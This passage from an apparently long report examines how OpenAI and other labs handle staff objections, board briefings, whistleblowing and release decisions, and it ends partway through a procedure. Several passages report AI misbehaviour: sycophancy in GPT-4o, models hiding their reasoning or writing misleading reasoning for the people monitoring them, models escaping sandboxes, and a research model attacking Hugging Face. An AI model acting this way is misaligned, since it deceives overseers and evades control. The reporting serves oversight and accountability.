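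Adult Mode also faced technical and commercial obstacles that had little to do with anyone's opinion of erotica. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The age check made too many mistakes. The Next Web puts its error rate at about 10% of users, while The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* says it misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. These may be different measures of the same system. At the second rate, ChatGPT could treat up to 12 million of its 100 million weekly users under 18 as adults. Some investors also saw little money in a feature that could damage the company's reputation.

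The critics of adult mode thus had two advantages that the Model Behavior team lacked in April 2025. Part of their case was a number anyone could understand, and the feature's expected gain was small. Staff objections may have helped, but nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effect from the effects of the investors, the lawsuits over users' deaths or the failed age check. OpenAI says it wants long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before it decides. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

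### The case for trusting users

This does not mean that testers should usually win these disagreements. People who build products are often wrong about what will help users. In 2009, Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft reported that only about a third of the ideas they had tested in controlled trials improved the measure they were meant to improve. Those ideas were for features rather than warnings about harm, but capable people had expected them to work.

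Expert testers are also few, and they share similar tastes. OpenAI's Model Behavior team had helped turn ChatGPT from a stiff assistant into a warm companion, so its instincts might not catch excessive warmth. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users. Any noticeable change will feel slightly off to somebody, and a company that stopped for every such remark would rarely improve anything. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the use of return rates by saying that people come back to a product they find useful, which is surely true of most of them.

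Within two days of the full rollout, users also exposed the fault in HH more clearly than any of OpenAI's tests had. The company's error was therefore to rely on clicks and return visits from a small trial without finding out what people thought of the conversations. User data are most reliable on things people can judge for themselves, such as whether an answer solved their problem, and much less reliable when the suspected fault is that the model makes people feel good.

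### Setting the rule before the results

A company could decide how to weigh testers' judgments against trial data before seeing either. The product and behaviour teams would first agree which user results count against an update. For ChatGPT, one might be a jump in hours of use among the heaviest users. Ten testers would then compare the old and new versions without knowing which was which, and each would write down any faults before discussing them with the others.

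If at least three testers named the same fault, the launch would wait for up to a week while evaluators built a test for it. The teams would set the passing score before running the test. An update that passed would go out even if the testers still disliked it, which protects product managers from doubts that no test result could settle. If evaluators could not build a test in time, an executive with no responsibility for usage targets would decide whether to launch and record the reasons.

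Suppose each tester has a 50% chance of reporting a serious fault that is present, and a 10% chance of reporting the same fault in a harmless update. The rule then pauses about 95% of the faulty updates and 7% of the harmless ones. If one update in 20 has the fault, about 41% of pauses will be justified. A pause is worth having when

chance that the fault is real × harm avoided > cost of the delay,

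so here the harm would need to be at least 2.4 times the cost of waiting. OpenAI had expected HH to be a fairly subtle update and did not even announce it in advance, so a week's delay would probably have cost little.

These figures assume that the extra test finds the fault, that testers judge independently, and that only one fault is possible. With five possible faults, the chance of pausing a harmless update rises to about 30%, and the company might want four matching reports instead of three. If testers had already compared notes on Slack, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

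In May 2025, OpenAI promised that testers' impressions could block a launch, but it did not specify how many testers must object, or how strongly. Without a threshold agreed beforehand, OpenAI can reject almost any set of objections as too weak and still say it kept its promise.

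## What executives and directors are told before a release

A dispute between testers and product managers may be reduced to one line in a briefing by the time it reaches the board. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendation to the company's leaders, who then brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for each major release. Directors therefore get their main account of a model from the people who want to release it. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee also gets regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release, and has "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams.

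An accurate briefing can still leave out a lot. Suppose nine advisers review tests of a three-week-old checkpoint, and seven recommend a launch on condition that two filters work. "The advisory group recommended deployment" is a fair summary, but it omits the two objectors, the condition and the checkpoint's age. A director who hears only that summary has no particular reason to ask about them.

Directors have even less information when someone decides that a model needs no review, because they then have no report to request.

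The best evidence about such briefings concerns OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, when it was preparing GPT-4 and its successors. In spring 2026, several former directors and staff testified about that period in Musk v. Altman, the suit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. That April, The New Yorker had published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents.

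### Three features for GPT-4

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. In 2023 Microsoft said that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. The board reviewed GPT-4, and its reviews included finding out what a model could do.

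In winter 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that this safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises. The New Yorker investigation reports that Toner found the discrepancy by asking for the documents.

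The safety board's papers would settle the matter, but the public accounts seem to rest on Toner's reading of them, so the book and the magazine may share a single source. Still, whether a panel approved a feature is a fairly simple fact, and Toner is unlikely to have misread it.

### The test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India who did not know they were trying a new model. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Madhyamam Online's summary of the New Yorker investigation, adds that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's clearance.

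Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, also testified that the test came before the review, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell thought this model posed no huge risk but wanted the company to "set strong precedents" while the stakes were low.

Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton told the New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

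Microsoft's account has changed. In a 2023 statement reported by Semafor, it said it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That could be accurate about 2020 but omit what happened in 2022. Its spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved, but Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. This confirmation is the strongest evidence that the test took place. The evidence for the missing review comes from Campbell's testimony and the magazine's reporting.

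It is less clear whether Altman withheld anything. Madhyamam Online also reports that nobody disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time. If "leadership" includes Altman, he could not have told the directors, because someone below him had not passed the news on, perhaps the people who had advised Microsoft against the test. If it means only the board, he may have known and said nothing.

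### A model that supposedly needed no review

Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that she answered "no" when lawyers asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth.

Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as confirming that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". That doesn't establish that the lawyers had required a review. Kwon may have told Altman that the question was still open, and Altman may have taken this as the answer he wanted. Murati, who knew both men and had spoken to them, did not believe that Altman had been truthful.

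Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who was charging Musk's side $1,500 an hour. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, but he was assuming that Molo's facts were correct. Neither his opinion nor Murati's testimony establishes that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its review. Her testimony concerns what Altman told her, and she had caught the discrepancy.

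Lawyers are also an odd choice to decide such a question alone, because the triggers for a review were capability thresholds. A lawyer can say what the agreement with Microsoft required once a model crossed a threshold, but not whether this model had crossed one. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the Safety Advisory Group settle unclear cases about coverage, which at least gives the decision to people who can interpret the test results.

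Murati could check what the chief executive told her because she was senior enough to ask the general counsel. A product manager told the same thing would probably have gone ahead with the launch. If OpenAI had required a short written decision for every exemption, signed by whoever made it, anyone on the project could have looked it up.

### Altman's answers and the verdict

Altman rejects these descriptions. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo named Murati, Toner, McCauley and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. The directors had dismissed him in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid", and he returned within days. He blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

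Altman also testified that he typically tells the truth but has told the occasional lie, and that he doubted whether candour was the full reason for his dismissal, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). In an 11 April blog post responding to the New Yorker, he had acknowledged mistakes such as avoiding conflict during the dispute with the board, according to AI Directory's summary. None of these answers explains what he told directors about the three features or what he knew about India.

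Toner had made similar complaints in public two years earlier, saying that Altman could always find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for whatever worried the directors. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment.

The witnesses against Altman had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss him, Murati runs another AI company, and the plaintiff owns a competitor. But three people in different posts testified that they could not rely on what he told them, and Murati's complaint is about a conversation with a named third person who could contradict her.

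The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). We can learn little about the briefings from the verdict, because the jurors had to decide Musk's claims about the charity. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that the judge had warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

### How the directors found out

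Toner learned about the features by asking for original papers, and McCauley learned about India from an employee outside the normal line of reporting. Neither got the information from the briefing itself. These cases may be unusual, since people have little reason to testify about a complete briefing, so we can't tell how often OpenAI's ordinary briefings were complete.

Directors can't read every document, but they can check some of what they hear. Suppose a briefing makes N factual claims, one of them false, and a director asks for the papers behind k of them at random. The chance of finding the false one is

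k / N.

If one of 20 claims is false and a director checks two at random, the chance of finding it is only 10%. The problem in the GPT-4 briefing was easier to find because two of the three claimed approvals were missing. Asking about one feature at random would have had a two-in-three chance of exposing it, and asking about two would have been certain to. Directors can improve these odds by first checking the claims that seem most contentious.

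Even a 10% chance of being caught may be enough to keep an executive honest in a briefing. At those odds, a false claim isn't worth making if the executive would lose more than ten times what the claim gains. Toner and McCauley's board eventually imposed a very heavy penalty, although the staff and Microsoft helped to reverse it within days.

Checking papers would not have revealed the India test, because the briefing didn't mention it. Directors could guard against omissions by asking before every release whether anyone outside the company has used a model that had not completed its required review. It is harder for an executive to deny an awkward event than to stay silent about it, particularly if the answer goes in the minutes. The question also protects executives who don't know the answer, because it gives them a reason to find out.

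Employees can tell directors things that nobody thought to ask about. This works only if the employee knows that the directors have not heard, which they may learn only by chance, and if the director knows what to do next. When the red-teamer Nathan Labenz approached a director about GPT-4, the director consulted the staff Labenz was criticising.

### The committee's delays

OpenAI's current Safety and Security Committee seems better informed than the company's directors were in 2022. When it reviewed o1 in 2024, it saw both the test results and the criteria OpenAI had used to judge whether the model was fit to launch. Seeing the criteria lets directors question a pass mark that staff have set too low, which they could not do if they were told only that the model had passed.

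The committee has also used its power to delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified on 12 May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information before a final review had often "wound up actually causing a delay". According to Not For Private Gain, he said the company had not pushed back.

Directors' power to request information may be more useful than their power to request a delay. A director who formally requests a delay has to explain what is wrong with the model, while one who requests missing data only has to notice that it is missing, and the launch cannot go ahead until someone supplies it.

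Kolter's testimony still leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee. It gives no model, date, length or reason for either formal delay, so a delay could mean anything from a two-day wait for a missing chart to two months spent rebuilding a safeguard against biological weapons. It is also unclear whether the directors spotted the problems themselves or a member of the safety staff pointed them out, and whether OpenAI then changed the model or only completed the paperwork.

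We would also need to know how many releases the committee reviewed. Two formal delays in ten reviews would suggest that the committee is quite demanding, while two in a hundred could mean that it seldom objects, or that staff expect awkward questions and fix most problems before the directors see them. The lack of pushback is just as hard to interpret, because leaders may respect the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that caused them little trouble.

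OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, too late to be one of Kolter's two cases. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Their warning reached the people who could act on it, but the committee's part in the decision is unclear.

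The committee's role in the events before the Hugging Face attack is also unclear. Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures. Briefings on major releases might well have left them out, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. A committee briefed mainly on launches could know very little about a research model, even while that model is attacking another company.

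### Directors without their own staff

Every member of the committee, which is part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, is a part-time director. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to helping it oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away money. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the company would give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but the contract governing this is not public.

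Not For Private Gain campaigns for stricter oversight of OpenAI, and staff could help the committee without being listed on a website. The campaign's report also emphasizes testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit and the company. Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company "ensures safety", but he was answering a question about who does safety research, so the remark is weak evidence about oversight.

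Still, the concern is reasonable. Suppose four directors each give the committee two eight-hour days a month. Together they have 64 hours a month to cover all models, incidents and policy changes. One full-time assistant would add about 160 hours, making the total three and a half times as large.

The assistant could read the Capabilities Report itself, keep a list of the commitments made in earlier briefings, and find out which evaluator to call. OpenAI's safety staff can already do all of this and know the models better, but they work for the leaders the committee oversees. With an assistant, information would pass through one more person, and directors could end up worse informed if they stop reading because the assistant reads for them. To avoid this, the assistant might mark the few pages that matter instead of writing more for directors to read.

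Staff would not solve every problem. In September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the two who had joined that July run companies that are OpenAI customers. After Altman's return in 2023, Campbell worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Altman testified that he had wanted a board that was stable and "would work with me". Any chief executive would want that, and a board that is always fighting management learns little from it. But directors who depend on the chief executive for information, and know less about safety than their predecessors, have more need of someone who can tell them what to ask.

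### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Much less is known about what Anthropic's directors and trustees hear before a release, or what Google DeepMind's councils do. The evidence is mostly the companies' written rules, and no one could have learned about the three features or the India test from OpenAI's rules alone. We have testimony about OpenAI because Musk sued it, so we can't judge whether the other two companies' briefings are better from the lack of similar stories about them.

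Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the evidence after the decision to go ahead. This timing might cause problems, because directors with concerns would have to ask to reverse a decision, which is harder than influencing one that is still open. It would also be useful to know which documents directors get, since the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was more worrying than the public one.

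Under Google DeepMind's 2025 rules, the councils could approve the response to a dangerous model themselves, which removed one handover between staff and the people deciding. But because senior executives ran the councils, an employee who wanted to report a missing review to someone outside management, as McCauley's informant did, could not have done so through them.

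## What staff can do when they disagree

An employee who objects to a release can put the objection in writing, appeal to a senior manager, go to the directors, organise colleagues, resign, report to a regulator or talk to the press. The options later in this list are usually harder on the employee and often come too late to affect the release.

### Objecting inside the company

Staff risk the least by putting an objection in writing. This creates dated evidence, which helps the employee if the company later punishes them or says that nobody raised the problem. Colleagues may resent it, though, and company lawyers often discourage written criticism because opponents can obtain it in a lawsuit.

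In June 2006, after the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery and put their objections on record. Foam on part of the fuel tank could still break off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they did not take the matter further because a stranded crew could shelter on the International Space Station. Discovery flew that July and returned safely. The dissent did not delay the launch, but Griffin knew about the risk when he accepted it, whereas the officials who approved the Challenger launch had not heard of any dispute.

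An appeal to a senior manager can change a plan directly, but the employee risks annoying the boss they bypassed, who may control their promotion and their team's computing time. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. This is one of the few public cases in which a release plan changed after staff objected, although it is unclear who took the concerns to whom.

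Going to the directors bypasses every manager, but the employee then depends on the directors to keep their name confidential and to judge the complaint independently. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors memos accusing chief executive Sam Altman of dishonesty. He sent them as disappearing emails because he feared a leak. The directors dismissed Altman within weeks but failed to prevent his return five days later, and the memos had no known effect on a model release. An ordinary evaluator would have found it much harder to get the directors' attention.

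### The letter that brought Altman back

Staff can put far more pressure on a company together than alone. On 20 November 2023, three days after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered them all jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever. OpenAI agreed late on 21 November to bring Altman back.

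The number of signatories protected each of them, because OpenAI could hardly dismiss nearly all its staff. American labour law also protects most employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it may not cover a protest about a model's danger to the public. Employees who didn't want to sign probably felt pressure from colleagues.

The letter is evidence of how much power staff can have, but not of how they would use it in a dispute about safety. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's removal had put the sale in doubt. They used their power to restore a chief executive whose candour the directors doubted. A threat to resign over a dangerous model would be much weaker if half the staff thought the model was safe.

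Reuters reported that researchers had also written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a powerful discovery. But a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter, so the Reuters report is poor evidence that a staff warning influenced the directors.

### Resigning, and the price of speaking afterwards

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, announced their departures in May 2024. OpenAI had already launched GPT-4o on 13 May, so their announcements could not have affected that release. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved their team. Staff who resign can criticise their employer more freely, but they lose access to internal evidence and can no longer take part in internal debates.

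Staff who leave may have signed away the right to criticise the company. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI employees who refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when they left could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Within days the company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms, which left them freer to criticise it but did not change any model release.

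In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to set up an anonymous route for raising concerns with directors, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They did not ask anyone to delay a particular model. Their requests appear most clearly in later law, although other campaigners wanted similar protections.

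OpenAI lost more safety staff in 2026. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, and the ethics chief, Chloé Bakalar, also left, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which cites a Financial Times report of frustration and burnout among staff. A reorganisation, exhaustion or a better job could explain any of these departures.

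David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained publicly why he quit. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with writing the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years. In an Atlantic essay of 3 October, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he proposes running AI labs like nuclear plants instead. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

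Robinson knew the launch process well, so his essay is good evidence that someone close to the work found it rushed. It is much weaker evidence that any of the 12 models was unsafe. Talk 1200's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) mentions the essay alongside a delayed release, but OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the essay appeared.

A departure alone should change an outsider's estimate of the risk only slightly. Suppose one release in ten is unsafe, and a senior safety employee leaves around the time of 30% of unsafe releases and 20% of safe ones. Learning that someone has left raises the chance that the release was unsafe from 10% to about 14%. The reasons people give for leaving, and any documents that support them, matter much more.

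### Reporting to a regulator

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's employment and exit agreements could deter staff from reporting to federal regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected the right to make such disclosures. The complaint had no known effect on any model release. It concerned securities rules because no American law then dealt specifically with warnings about frontier models.

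California's SB 53 now protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI expects this group to include most safety staff, but a court may have to settle the boundary. Older Californian law protects any employee who reports a legal violation to the authorities or to someone at the company with power to investigate it.

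The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects many more kinds of people than SB 53, but it takes effect through national laws and may do little for an employee in San Francisco. The table compares both laws with Anthropic's internal policy.

| | SB 53 and related Californian law | EU law | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
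| Who has protection | Safety staff for reports of danger; any employee for reports of illegality | Staff, contractors, applicants, former staff, shareholders and directors, plus relatives and helpers at risk of retaliation | Staff |
| What they may report | Catastrophic danger or a breach of law | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act and some other EU law | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
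| Who may receive it | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The employer's internal channel or a public authority | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a director if the report concerns the officer |
| What must follow, and when | At large developers, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to officers and directors | Acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months, or six for an authority in justified cases | Prompt investigation, and quarterly updates to the board |
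| Going public | No explicit protection | Protection in limited cases, such as imminent danger or an authority's failure to act | No non-disparagement terms that could impede safety concerns |

SB 53 requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee who finds that the company missed a deadline can report the breach.

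The quarterly reports to directors may arrive too late to affect a launch. Suppose a company sends them every 91 days, and an employee raises a concern a week before a launch that is equally likely to fall at any point in that cycle. The chance that a scheduled report reaches the directors before the launch is 7/91, or about 8%. With 28 days' notice, it rises to 31%. The law sets only a minimum frequency, so a company could forward urgent warnings immediately.

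SB 53 gives more help to an employee who has already suffered retaliation. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its motives. Employees can also ask a court for an urgent order against the company and recover legal fees if they win.

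SB 53's protections have some wide gaps, however. LawAI points out that they don't cover contractors or outside evaluators, although companies rely on both to test models. The law counts only certain kinds of incident as catastrophic, and its threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who expects 49 deaths and no breach of the law may therefore have no protection. LawAI also compares the $10,000 penalty for retaliation with the $1 million maximum for other violations. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more than $10,000. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticises the law's exception for lawful activity by the federal government.

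A protected report may still have no effect. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the release is legal, and the office needs experts who can tell whether a warning is right. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* reports that the office has announced plans to hire an AI specialist.

### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

An Anthropic employee who suspects that the company has broken its own safety policy can report this anonymously or by name. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires at least one possible recipient to be an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer also approves releases, and so might otherwise be judging their own decision. The company promises to document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk,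 it must promptly tell the board.

In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) also published a process for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is useful because many people notice something odd before they are ready to accuse anyone. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reviewed an earlier version of the reporting policy and noted that it did not cover every kind of misconduct. Anthropic said that its other policies, which it had not published, covered the rest.

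The process suits an employee who finds that a required test never took place, but it is less useful to one who thinks a permitted release is unwise. The current policy leaves a lot to the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so a bad decision may not break any rule.

Anthropic gives that second employee another way to object. At least 200 staff receive its unredacted risk reports, and the company collects internal criticism of the reports. The two deciders see the criticism before they approve a report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it afterwards. The board and Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models create the same risks anyway. In those cases, directors can act on staff criticism before the decision is made.

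### Talking to outsiders and the press

The law may not protect an employee who tells an outside safety organisation about a problem. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with such an organisation. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident, although "talking to METR" was his job. According to their letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

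ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 would probably not protect what they told METR, because private evaluators are not on the law's list of who can receive protected reports. The researchers might have a claim if OpenAI had punished them for a protected report to managers.

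In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they warned that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors the following month, but Altman had made that promise before the dismissals, so the letter may have had no effect.

Journalists can put pressure on a company within days. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents, including research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls, to The Wall Street Journal and the US securities regulator. About two weeks after the Journal began publishing the stories, Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children. This is a rare case of a leak preceding a change to a planned release, but the leak may not have been the only cause, because 44 attorneys general had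 already asked Facebook that May to drop the product.

Haugen had legal protection for reporting to the regulator, but much less for giving documents to a newspaper. An AI company employee who leaks documents to a newspaper risks dismissal, a lawsuit and the loss of future work, and may also expose technical details that help attackers. These are good reasons to try other channels first, provided that someone responds in time.

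### What employees told Axios

The Axios investigation *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

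Some sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and employees who knew the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training for more security work.

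Anthropic makes a good point about internal use. Keeping a model inside the company stops customers from misusing it, but the models behind the Hugging Face attack caused damage during internal tests. Outsiders also learn less about a model that isn't released publicly.

The investigation is good evidence that serious doubts exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. Two dozen anonymous sources are a small and probably unrepresentative sample for companies with thousands of employees, and some may not work there. The doubts are at least plausible, because company leaders have expressed similar ones. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

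There is much less evidence that these doubts changed any plans. Anthropic delayed training but did not attribute the delay to staff objections. OpenAI said only that its requirements could slow releases. The companies had not released the models in question, so executives had not yet overruled the employees who wanted to hold them back.

### Four proposed repairs

A company could give dissent more weight without granting safety staff a veto. A veto might lead executives to appoint more compliant reviewers. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett (2023) proposes an internal audit team that checks whether the company's risk controls work and reports to the board. This team would be distinct from the managers who run the controls and the specialists who oversee them. An auditor might have found that OpenAI was running dangerous hacking tests without its usual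 monitors.

In 2002 internal auditors at WorldCom, an American telephone company, uncovered billions of dollars of false accounting. The chief financial officer asked their leader, Cynthia Cooper, who partly reported to him, to postpone the work. She went to the audit committee instead, and the company soon disclosed the fraud and dismissed him. But the fraud had been running for more than a year, which suggests that audit is better at exposing bad practice than at stopping an imminent launch.

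Schuett warns that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that outside auditors may be more independent, but companies have to trust them with sensitive information. It also notes that frequent audits stay current but take more time from the people being audited.

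Safety staff could also report to someone outside the product line, which would make it harder for an executive with a launch target to cut their budget or block their promotion. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns during the 2007–08 financial crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Well-run banks may have been more likely to choose board reporting, so the comparison doesn't prove that the arrangement helped.

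OpenAI has moved the other way by merging safety with research. Its president, Greg Brockman, defended the related decision to spread preparedness work among other teams as a "deeper integration" of safety and model development. He has a point, because a separate safety team may hear about problems late and struggle to get help from the people who train the models. A company could let evaluators work beside researchers but have the board's committee set the evaluators' budget and approve any dismissal. That would keep most of the benefit of integration and give product executives less power over the evaluators.

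Written minority opinions would help keep reviewers' doubts from being lost in summaries. Any reviewer who disagreed with a recommendation could write a page, and the company would have to send it unedited to the directors before the decision. Anthropic comes close, but its policy does not promise that criticism will be sent unedited, and directors usually receive it after approval.

The US State Department has let diplomats send dissenting messages to its leaders since 1971. In 2017, about 1,000 diplomats signed one against President Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary said they should accept the policy or leave, and the administration kept pursuing the ban. Leaders at an AI company can likewise ignore a reviewer's minority opinion as easily as any other advice. Reviewers might also start writing minority opinions to protect themselves, and directors who receive ten for every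 launch will soon stop reading them carefully.

An anonymous survey before launch could reach people who would never write such a page. In 2016 Boeing surveyed employees who carried out safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator. According to a later congressional investigation, 39% reported potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX came two years later. The survey gave managers an early measure of pressure that individual employees had reason to hide, though it did not identify the fault in that aircraft.

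Such surveys have to be short and carefully worded, and people on small teams may not trust a promise of anonymity. Missing answers are also hard to interpret. If 30 of the 40 people closest to a model reply and six oppose the launch, the number of opponents could be from six to 16. Asking about facts as well as opinions would help, such as whether the launch summary omits a result the employee considers important. A director can follow up on that answer before the launch, even without knowing who gave it.

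## How to work out who shaped a particular release

A director can ask staff about a launch before it happens, but almost everyone else has to reconstruct the decision afterwards from documents. These usually record what a company did but not who argued for it. Journalists, directors, regulators and researchers can use the following procedure.

1. List the dated decisions about the model, including those on training, staff use and access as well as the launch.
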